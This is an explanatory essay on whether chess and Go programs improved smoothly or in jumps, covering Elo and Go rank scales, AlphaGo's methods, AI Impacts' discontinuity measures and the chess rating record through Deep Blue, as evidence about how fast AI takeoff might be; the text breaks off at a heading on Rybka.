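# Did game-playing AI improve smoothly or in jumps, and what that means for takeoff speed

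## How playing strength and takeoff speed are defined

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no dice and no hidden information. The first complete chess program dates from about 1957, and because tournament players have ratings, researchers can place a program on the same scale as a beginner or a world champion. The two games therefore provide one of the longest records of machines approaching and then passing human ability. Forecasters have studied that record for hints about whether general AI, meaning a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, will arrive gradually or suddenly.

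Chess suggests progress in small steps. Its programs gained roughly 50 rating points a year for decades, according to Swedish Chess Computer Association figures in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Go looks more like a leap, because programs went from strong amateur level to beyond the best professionals in about two years. In 2015 the best commercial programs still played like strong amateurs. That October, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that a newer version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016, and that another had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals by January 2017.

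People draw opposite lessons from the history of game-playing AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects general AI to arrive abruptly, said in a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took the gradual side, that AlphaGo contained very little new technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, covers technology more broadly and gives a low base rate for large jumps, which would make chess typical and Go an exception. Much of the disagreement depends on the units used to measure progress.

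### Elo ratings

An Elo rating, after its inventor Arpad Elo, is a number whose only job is to predict results. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Take a gap of 100 points: 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger player should collect 1/1.56 of the points, or 64%. At 200 points the share is 1/1.32, or 76%. At 400 it is 1/1.1, or 91%, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Ratings move when results differ from the prediction. Under the US formula on MetroWest Chess' *ratings risk and odds*, a player's new rating is the old one plus 32 times the difference between actual and expected score, so beating an equal earns 16 points and beating someone 400 points stronger earns 29.

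The international chess federation's regulations (FIDE, 2023) describe the scale as arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. People also disagree about which curve should convert those differences into expected scores. In *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, François Labelle (2016) gives an example in which A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The formula above gives A a 94.1% chance of beating C, while a version based on the normal distribution, apparently Elo's original choice, gives 95.4%. Real games fit neither version exactly. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* counts 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, in which the favourites scored 88.2%, slightly below the theoretical 91%. Small errors like these can add up over a long range, because beginners and world champions aren't measured against each other directly but are connected through a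 chain of players in between.

AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and the highest human rating ever at 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. The human range in chess is therefore about 2,100 points. Taken literally, the formula predicts that the beginner would score about six points in a million games against Carlsen. According to Stafford in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, a strong club player might be rated 1,800, and Garry Kasparov was rated 2,795 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

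### Ranks and stones in Go

Go players, who place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory, have an older way of stating strength. Amateurs start at 25 kyu and count down to 1 kyu, then count up from 1 dan to 8 dan. Professionals have a separate ladder from 1 dan to 9 dan, and the Japanese Go association Nihon Ki-in's *Dan and Kyu ranks* describes those ranks as incomparably stronger. When two amateurs of different rank meet, the weaker one normally gets one free handicap stone on the board per rank of difference before play begins. Players therefore measure gaps in strength by stones, so a player three stones stronger than another can give three stones and still have an even game.

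Professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ranks. The European Go Federation (EGF) sets amateur ranks 100 points apart, with 1 dan at 2,100. It provisionally places a professional 1 dan at 2,700, level with an amateur 7 dan, and sets professional ranks only 30 points apart. All nine professional ranks therefore fit into about two and a half stones. Professional and amateur dan ranks are easy to confuse. Fan Hui was a professional 2 dan, and Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, was an amateur 2 dan on the online server KGS, but those two ranks are more than five stones apart on the federation's scale.

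How many Elo points is a stone worth? In the AlphaGo paper, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, equate one amateur dan on KGS with 230 points, or a 79% chance of winning. But no single figure works at every level. Weak players blunder so often that a stone's advantage decides few games, whereas a professional seldom lets it slip. Labelle collected estimates from several places, and they spread widely:

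| Players | Elo points per stone | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pandanet server, median player about 4 kyu | about 50 | The server's points system |
| KGS server, 30 to 5 kyu | 148 | The server's rating formula |
| KGS server, 2 dan and above | 226 | The server's rating formula |
| Professionals | about 300 | Labelle's extrapolation from how compensation points for White change results |

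Even for middling players, the two servers' figures for the Elo value of a stone differ by a factor of three. The EGF calculates expected scores with a formula it adopted in 2021. For players rated r₁ and r₂ on the EGF scale, the first player's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(β(r₂) − β(r₁))), with β(r) = −7 ln(3300 − r). Converted to Elo, this makes a stone worth about 39 points between 20 and 19 kyu, 97 between 1 kyu and 1 dan, and 187 between 6 and 7 dan.

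The choice of unit can change the shape of a trend. A program that gained exactly one stone every year would follow a straight line in stones but a steepening curve in Elo. The difference between the two scales is greatest near perfect play. Go lore puts a perfect player about three stones above the top professionals, so hardly any stones remain to be gained at that level. But nobody could ever beat a perfect player in an even game, so Labelle lists the last stones as worth a practically infinite number of Elo points.

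### How the programs choose a move

No program can play chess or Go perfectly by examining every continuation, because there are too many. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and games last about 80 moves, which gives roughly 10^123 lines of play. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and games last about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10^360.

The classic chess program limits its search by stopping early. It tries each move, each reply and so on to some depth, then scores the resulting positions with a formula called an evaluation function. Programmers wrote these formulas by hand, assigning points for features such as an extra pawn or a safe king. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming each side picks its best move, and ignores branches that cannot affect the choice. Deep Blue played this way. The approach also produced superhuman play in checkers and Othello,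 but it failed in Go because nobody could write a formula that reliably distinguished good positions from bad ones.

Monte Carlo tree search does not need an evaluation formula. The program plays a fast, partly random game from the current position to the end, records who won, and repeats this thousands of times, using the average result as its evaluation. It also builds a tree of moves and records how often each one has been tried and how well it has done. Each new simulation follows the moves with the highest average result plus a bonus, which shrinks the more a move is tried. The program therefore searches promising moves more deeply while still trying the others. With unlimited simulations, the method converges on perfect play. It reached strong amateur level on the computers of the early 2010s, aided by statistics on which moves experts tend to choose.

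AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Its policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability. Silver and colleagues (2016) first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on KGS, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time (the previous best was 44%). They then had it play against earlier copies of itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. A value network learned to estimate who was winning from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, because it had memorised the results when trained on positions from the same game. In the search, the policy network narrowed the choice of moves and the value network evaluated the positions at the end of each line. AlphaGo still ran fast playouts, and it played best when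 it weighted their results and the value network's estimates equally.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned without human games, starting from random moves. It used a single network to propose moves and estimate the winner, and it did not use playouts. Silver and colleagues (2017) explain that a search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network would on its own. The program therefore plays itself using search, and training moves the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the search better, which produces better games for further training.

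### What takeoff means

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. Some writers use the word for the period in which AI transforms the world. These periods can happen at different times, since a laboratory could have a highly capable system for years before it affected the economy.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the book, points out that duration matters because it limits what anyone could do in response. Bostrom also gives a simple equation in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. If the system itself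 starts to supply that effort, each improvement can speed up the next.

Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that uses world output instead. Takeoff counts as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for past exceptions to the general pattern, in which the economy doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, so a fast takeoff would be the first exception in five thousand years.

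World output is a questionable measure of takeoff speed, though. Yudkowsky accepts that the test would classify the scenario he expects as fast, but objects that growth depends on regulation and adoption as much as on AI's ability. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output if approval still takes months. He thinks growth could stay near 5% until a sufficiently capable system destroys the world. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also objects to using output this way. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses a more direct measure of ability, the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

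People use "fast" and "slow" to describe both how quickly change happens and how sudden it is. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), separates the two by treating change as sudden when it is surprising. Extremely fast growth can still follow a predictable curve, and progress over decades can include jumps that nobody expected. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because useful AI would speed up AI research throughout. Here, "gradual" means that weaker systems have large effects before the strongest arrive, however quickly that happens, and "fast" means that the rest of the world has no time to adapt. Chess and Go ratings bear most directly on suddenness because they show whether playing strength stayed on its earlier trend,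 but they don't measure world output.

Takeoff scenarios also differ in who has the powerful AI. In the 2008 exchange that became Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson asked what lets one competitor pull far ahead of all the others, a topic Yudkowsky called "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Hanson said the lead widens, for example, when a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows when leaked information lets rivals copy the leader. The size of the lead can vary independently of takeoff speed. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Hanson expects an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, with no jump around human-level AI and with capable systems in many hands. Christiano also expects very rapid growth spread over many systems, while Yudkowsky expects a jump and a few systems far ahead of everything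 else.

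## What counts as a jump in a performance trend

To say that AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go, one has to know what the trend was and how far above it a result must land to count as a break. AI Impacts worked out a rule for this while looking for abrupt advances in the history of technology. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the size of a discontinuity is a number of years:

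discontinuity = (new result − result the old trend predicted) / old rate of progress per year

Suppose the best chess program had a rating of 2,500 last year, and the record had been rising by 50 points a year. The trend predicts 2,550 for this year. If a new program reaches 2,750, it is 200 points above the prediction, which is a jump of four years at the old rate. AI Impacts gets the same answer by counting the 250-point gain as five years of progress and subtracting the one year that passed. If the old trend was exponential, the calculation uses percentage growth instead of points. Under this rule, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has not jumped, because it has only caught up with its trend.

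AI Impacts reports jumps of more than ten years of progress and calls those of more than a hundred years large. The large ones matter most for AI, because AI Impacts thinks a single group would probably need one to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

These thresholds are much easier to reach in some fields than in others, because a jump is measured in years of progress at the old rate. At 50 Elo points a year, a ten-year jump in chess takes 500 points, enough to score about 95% against the program that the trend predicted. A hundred-year jump would take 5,000 points, more than twice the human range, so no chess program could realistically have made one. Large jumps were much easier in building height. The tallest buildings had grown from five metres to 13 over seven thousand years, about a millimetre a year, when the Egyptians built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser. On a straight-line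 trend, that one building equalled more than 40,000 years of progress.

A result can also be far from the best-guess trend without being very surprising if the earlier data were sparse or noisy. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher judge whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and calls the jumps that did so "robust".

### How often other technologies jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) applies the rule to 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans and explosives.

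| | More than 10 years | More than 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events account for all 14 large, robust jumps. They are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Some famous advances are not on this list. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that penicillin produced no jump in American syphilis deaths, and that AlexNet, the neural network known for its 2012 advance in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

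Nearly a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had a large, robust jump, but its researchers had deliberately looked for jumps. They collected around ninety suggestions through online questions, personal contacts and a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then studied the cases they could find data for. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar technologies. Even so, Katja Grace, who led the write-up, concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

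Jumps were much more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. Sixteen of these trends accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends that came closer to measuring a product's whole purpose had two jumps in total, neither of them large. A chess rating measures nearly everything people want from a chess program, so those six are probably the better comparison, although the sample is small.

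Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 12 of them big. If a third of the big ones would also pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which is a guess, the share with a large, robust jump is 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%. The sample is fairer, but the measurements are much weaker because Sempere mostly judged each technology from its Wikipedia entry. Sempere also admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them.

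### Choosing a scale

The computer scientist Ed Felten had described the rise in chess ratings as linear, and some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten answered with a second scale, ExpElo, which is simply the exponential of the Elo rating. If a player with rating R gets the new score E = 10^(R/400), the formula for expected results becomes

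expected score of A against B = E_A / (E_A + E_B)

Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, and the predictions are identical. But a program that gains 50 Elo points a year multiplies its ExpElo by 1.33 a year, doubling it about every 2.4 years, so the same progress is a straight line in Elo and an exponential in ExpElo. Felten prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the argument about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts human players into classes that are each 200 points wide.

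Changing the scale changes the size of a jump only if the trend line doesn't change with it. Suppose the record before the invented program had climbed from 2,000 to 2,500 over ten years. On the ExpElo scale, with the 2,000-point program set to 1, the old record is 17.8 and the new program scores 75. Against an exponential trend, the new program is four years early, as before. Against a straight line through the same numbers, which rises by 1.68 a year, it is 33 years early. AI Impacts chooses between a linear and an exponential trend according to how the data look, so its method would normally avoid this mistake.

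Sami Liedes rejected both scales in a comment on Felten's post, arguing that players can only be ranked by strength. Any numbers assigned to them are therefore arbitrary, and how fast those numbers grow is no evidence of a general trend. Felten replied that this is arguably right for chess, but that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition system gets wrong.

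Liedes's objection goes a little too far even for chess. The share of points this year's best program takes from last year's is a fact about games, and it measures the size of the advance as well as which program is stronger. A program that takes 76% of the points has made a smaller advance than one that takes 99%. Long chains of such margins are less reliable. Elo ratings assume that the margins add in a particular way, and Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that this can fail badly. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A is the best of the three because it beats both of the others. But if everyone plays everyone equally often, B collects more points overall and gets the highest Elo rating.

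Felten also points out that chess skill has a ceiling. A player who makes one mistake every hundred moves, in games where each side makes fifty, gets through about half of all games without an error. Those games are draws against a perfect opponent, so the player scores at least 25% and is within about 200 rating points of perfection. The computer scientist Ken Regan used this kind of reasoning to estimate that perfect play would rate around 3,600, when the best conventional program, Stockfish, was at about 3,400. If Regan was right, a program that went from Stockfish's level to perfect play overnight would have gained only 200 points, or four years of progress at the usual 50 points a year. A trend can therefore look free of jumps partly because there is no room left for a large one.

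The scales so far all measure results, but a chess program's progress can also be measured by inputs such as speed. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, points out that each doubling of a program's speed also doubles the number of positions it examines, so repeated doublings produce exponential growth on that measure. Search depth grows only with the logarithm of speed. With 35 legal moves per position and no shortcuts, a program must run 35 times as fast to look one move further ahead. Its Elo rating rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling. The same improvements could therefore be accurately described as explosive or as slow and steady, depending on the measure. Grace adds that any progress that is slowing on one measure is accelerating on some other. To judge whether a self-improving system would speed up, she suggests measuring its output in the same units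 as the effort that goes into it.

Scales with only two values produce the sharpest jumps. No chess program had beaten a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament conditions until Deep Blue did in 1997, so that measure shows no progress for decades and then success in a single match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general effect. A model's underlying score z rises smoothly with its size s, for example as z = a log s + b, but the test records only whether z is above a threshold, so the recorded result goes straight from fail to pass.

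Researchers have argued for years over whether coarse scoring explains sudden gains in language models. Early models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on similar arithmetic problems and found smooth improvement. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, don't accept partial credit as a good measure of arithmetic, because a model that writes 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also describe experiments in which jumps persisted on continuous measures, so a finer scale removes some jumps but not all.

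### Choosing the trend line, the systems and the dates

AI Impacts computes the old rate as the average between the last result before the new one and some earlier result, and a researcher decides how far back to go. This decision can matter more than the new result. If the invented chess record had risen by 50 points a year over a decade but by only 20 a year recently, the program with 2,750 would be four years early on the long trend and 11.5 years early on the short one. It would be reported as a discontinuity only if the researcher used the short trend.

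Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the shape of the trend line. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' growth was faster than exponential and closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the eleven jumps in the warships' own tonnage disappear. The hyperbola may not forecast better, though, even though it fits the past data better. It implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

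A record also depends on which systems qualify for it. Aeroplanes got steadily faster from 1903, but they couldn't compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts counts this as a 351-year jump in the speed at which a military payload could cross, although the speed of planes had not jumped. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* gives a small example from 2008, when the Swedish rating list added faster computers and a new program at the same time and the top rating moved four years ahead of its trend.

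Ratings also depend on who plays whom whenever results can go in a circle, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C and C usually beating A, as Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*. This is probably a minor problem for chess and Go, where such circles are rarer than in a video game like StarCraft II. It is a better reason to be cautious about the rating of a new program that has played only a few opponents.

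A performance trend can look smoother when it includes more systems. Much of the evidence for sudden gains in language models comes from a handful of famous models. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined two collections of openly available models, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests.

How often someone measures a trend affects the size of its jumps in a similar way. Suppose chess programs had been gaining 50 points a year and then gained 250 a year for three years. A list with a new entry every year would show no jump of more than four years, and AI Impacts' method would soon treat the faster pace as a new trend. If the list had no new entries until the end of those three years, the same progress would appear as a single gain of 750 points, which is 15 years of progress in three, or a jump of 12 years.

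Historical records often have gaps of this kind. AI Impacts counted European books at intervals of 50 or 100 years and found five jumps, including one after the invention of printing that was not much bigger than others in nearby centuries. Two early cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts suspects it doesn't know about the machines in between.

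### Sudden, fast, surprising and secret

People use "discontinuous" loosely for progress that was fast, that experts failed to predict, or that a company kept secret until it was finished. These often go together, but each can occur without a discontinuity.

Progress can speed up sharply without a jump. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164. Yet the record never got ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier results, because the new cars came in such quick succession. (Fitting a separate line to each period does give four jumps, of 12 to 25 years.) A jump can also occur without lasting progress afterward. After the jump in height at Djoser, pyramids kept getting taller for about a century, but then nobody built anything higher for nearly four thousand years. Still, a jump is some evidence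 of faster progress to come. Of the 38 trends, Grace counted 15 with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

Surprise depends on what experts believed, which may be quite different from what the trend implies. In the 1980s, physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. A ceramic discovered in 1986 superconducted at around that temperature and won its discoverers a Nobel Prize, but it was not far above the trend; AI Impacts measures it as 26 years early. The larger jump, of 140 years, came in 1987 from a related material that superconducted at over 90 kelvin. By then, physicists already knew that ceramics were worth trying.

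Experts can also predict a jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach at least about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far above the speed of any plane of the 1950s. Anyone following the steady improvement of rockets could have worked out that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump as soon as a rocket had the range. The Soviet R-7 made that jump in 1957, about 500 years ahead of the trend.

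The definition is hardest to apply when progress is secret. Suppose one laboratory makes the gains of 250 points a year on its own and announces nothing for three years. Its staff never see a jump of more than four years, but everyone else sees a 12-year jump on the day of the announcement. AI Impacts' rules assign progress with no known date to the end of the period in which it happened, so the size of the jump would depend on whether the laboratory later published its dated test results. The same issue arises for AlphaGo, which DeepMind developed privately between public matches.

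One commenter on Sempere's post thought these smooth curves were nearly useless for judging AI risk. The commenter argued that calling progress continuous helps no one if a few researchers watched a number climb while nobody else knew about it or understood its importance. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decisions. By that standard, large European ships arrived suddenly for the Aztecs, even though Europeans had learned to build them gradually.

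The laboratory's own results are more useful for judging how research advances and whether its next system will resemble the last. The public record shows how much warning everyone else had, which affects whether they could have adapted. A secret project can also make a jump that is just as abrupt to the people working on it. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The Manhattan Project was secret, but its scientists had no series of steadily stronger bombs to reveal, because a nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material to sustain itself.

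## Chess ratings since the 1950s

Chess programs have a much fuller record than ships or explosives, but nobody rated the earliest ones. In 1951, Alan Turing published a program that could play a complete game, though he worked out its moves by hand. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a 1962 program from MIT, which examined 1,100 positions a second, was the first to play credibly. Mac Hack VI, by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, was the first with a tournament rating. It entered about half a dozen human tournaments from 1967. Greenblatt recalled, in a passage Jonathan Schaeffer quotes for ChessBase, that it had an official US rating of 1,523.

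The entries marked "Swedish list" below are the year-end leaders on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list, except the 2023 entry, which is from May.

| Year | Program | Rating | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | 1,523 | Humans |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | about 2,190 | One human, six games |
| Early 1980s | Belle, Cray Blitz | above 2,200 | Humans |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | Programs (Swedish list) |
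| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,552 | Humans |
| 1988 | Mephisto MM 4 | 1,993 | Programs (Swedish list) |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | about 2,850 to 2,880 | One human, six games |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2,418 | Programs (Swedish list) |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2,935 | Programs (Swedish list) |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,238 | Programs (Swedish list) |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3,241 | Programs (Swedish list) |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3,502 | Programs (Swedish list) |
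| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3,573 | Programs (Swedish list) |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3,610 | Programs (Swedish list) |
| 2025 | Stockfish | 3,707 | Programs (Top Chess Engine Championship) |
| 2026 | Stockfish 19 | 3,905 | Programs (Stefan Pohl's list) |

### Two kinds of rating

The ratings from play against people are based on very few games. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts the number of notable human-computer games under standard tournament conditions over 40 years in the low hundreds, with a dozen at most for any major version of a machine. The rating for Northwestern University's Chess 4.7 comes from a single match in 1978 against David Levy, an international master rated 2,380 who had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. The program scored 1.5 points out of six, which corresponds to a rating 191 below Levy's, or about 2,190.

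Regan checked these old ratings by looking at the moves instead of the results. He had a strong program, Rybka 3, evaluate the legal moves in each position, then used a model based on thousands of human games to convert a player's accuracy into a rating. Chess 4.7 was rated 2,120, plus or minus 490 points. The margins are wide for nearly every early machine, but Regan concluded from the new ratings taken together that the early estimates were basically right.

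The Swedish list has the opposite problem. It measures the gaps between programs well, because the association had them play thousands of games against each other on standard computers, but their level on the human scale is much less certain. The association last adjusted the list to games against humans in 2000, and it couldn't do so now because the best human players would lose almost every game. Stefan Pohl, who has tested programs for years, writes in *VLTC Stockfish testing* (2026) that realistic human ratings for programs no longer exist. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, and simply sets the latest Stockfish release at 3,905.

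The two scales can diverge for several reasons. A program that searches one move further than an otherwise identical program will often beat it, while the two might do about equally well against people, who make other kinds of mistakes. The pool of opponents also changes, so a program's rating can fall even when the program stays the same. Deep Rybka 4 dropped 28 points on the Swedish list, from 3,221 at the end of 2012 to 3,193 on the same type of computer in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), and Stockfish 9 also dropped 28 points, from 3,502 in 2018 to 3,474 in 2022.

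The measured rate of progress also depends on how ratings are calculated. Two groups of testers, CCRL and CEGT, have rated many of the same programs since the mid-2000s. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* compares the best single-processor program on each list and finds that between 2006 and 2021 ratings rose 585 points on CCRL (39 a year) but 778 on CEGT (about 52 a year). The lists use different rating software, and the grandmaster and chess programmer Larry Kaufman has suggested that the difference comes from how CCRL's software counts draws.

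Still, the older ratings against humans and the Swedish list rose at similar rates. From Mac Hack in 1967 to Deep Thought in 1988, the best rating against humans rose by 1,029 points, or 49 a year. The Swedish record rose by 1,942 points between 1984 and 2020, or 54 a year. In *Computer Chess*, a 1994 article in Dr. Dobb's, L. Stephen Coles fitted a straight line to the best programs' ratings and got 40 points a year since 1960. Grace put the rate over four decades at about 50. These estimates share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The chart in Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) isn't independent evidence either, because it also uses Swedish ratings, some of them copied by hand from a video.

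Chess programs may have improved in a jump in the 1970s, when programmers adopted iterative deepening. A program using this method searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and uses each round to decide which moves to examine first in the next. Monty Newborn, who helped organise the first computer championship in 1970, recalled that this took programs from "weak class A" to almost master level in one or two years, or roughly from 1,800 to somewhere short of 2,200 in US ratings. A gain of 350 points in two years would have put programs five years ahead of a trend of 50 points a year. But Newborn was recalling this decades later, and there are too few ratings from the period to check his account.

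### Deep Blue

IBM built Deep Blue to beat the world champion. The 1997 version had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). It never appeared on the Swedish list, which covered chess computers and PC programs that people could buy, so its rating has to come from its games with Kasparov.

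Deep Blue won the match by 3.5 to 2.5, a score of 58%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 58 points. Kasparov's rating was 2,795 by the figure given earlier, or 2,820 according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, so Deep Blue performed at between 2,853 and 2,878. Six games are very few, though. If Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, the same calculation would give Deep Blue a rating 117 points lower, which is more than two years of normal progress.

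Regan's analysis of the moves gives the 1997 Deep Blue a rating of 2,850, plus or minus 190. The 1996 version, which lost to Kasparov by four points to two, rates slightly higher, at 2,915. IBM had more than doubled the number of chips between the matches and redesigned the evaluation function, so the later machine was probably stronger. But the margins are so wide that the ratings don't show a leap between the two matches. Regan also warns that his method partly measures how much a player resembles the chess engine Rybka.

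Deep Thought, built by some of the people who built Deep Blue, is the natural starting point for a trend in specially built machines. It was rated 2,552 in 1988. At 50 points a year, the trend would have reached about 3,000 in 1997, so Deep Blue reached its rating two and a half to three years later than the trend predicts. At Coles's 40 points a year, the trend reaches 2,912 and Deep Blue is about a year late. Regan describes a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which Deep Blue's rating is lower still, at 2,700 to 2,750, well below the chart's trend line.

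Coles had also extended the trend line for the best programs' ratings. It met the line for the best humans, which was rising by about two points a year, in 1997 at roughly 2,820. By that forecast, made three years in advance, Deep Blue was at most about a year early. Specialists' forecasts had been less accurate. In 1990 Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon concluded that searching more deeply, without more chess knowledge, would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Thought's builders projected a rating of 3,400 for a machine that looked 14 or 15 half-moves ahead. Coles repeated that figure for Deep Blue and thought it might beat the champion in 1994, ahead of his own trend line. The finished machine searched about 12 half-moves ahead in three minutes, not counting the sequences it searched further, and played at a level between the projections of Berliner's group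 and Deep Thought's builders.

Compared with the PC programs, Deep Blue looks much more like a jump. The top program on the Swedish list was rated 2,337 at the end of 1996, and the list had been rising by 59 points a year since 1984. Deep Blue was about 460 to 480 points above the level this trend predicts for 1997, which is eight years of progress. At 50 points a year, the lead would be nine to ten years, just short of AI Impacts' threshold. An error of 100 points in matching the Swedish scale to the human one would change these estimates by about two years in either direction.

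But this gap existed long before the match. In 1988 Deep Thought was 559 points above the top program on the Swedish list, and in 1997 Deep Blue was 435 to 460 points above that year's top program. If the scales are even roughly comparable, PC programs had been catching up with specially built machines. Deep Blue looks like a jump only if it is added to a series of consumer products without its predecessors.

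PC programs reached Deep Blue's level within a decade. By the Swedish list, they did so in 2006, when Rybka passed 2,850. Match results suggest an earlier date. In 2002 the PC program Deep Fritz drew an eight-game match with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, and in 2003 Kasparov drew matches with two other programs. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. PC programs therefore took between five and nine years to catch up, depending on whether one uses the matches or the list.

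### Rybka and the new computers of 2008

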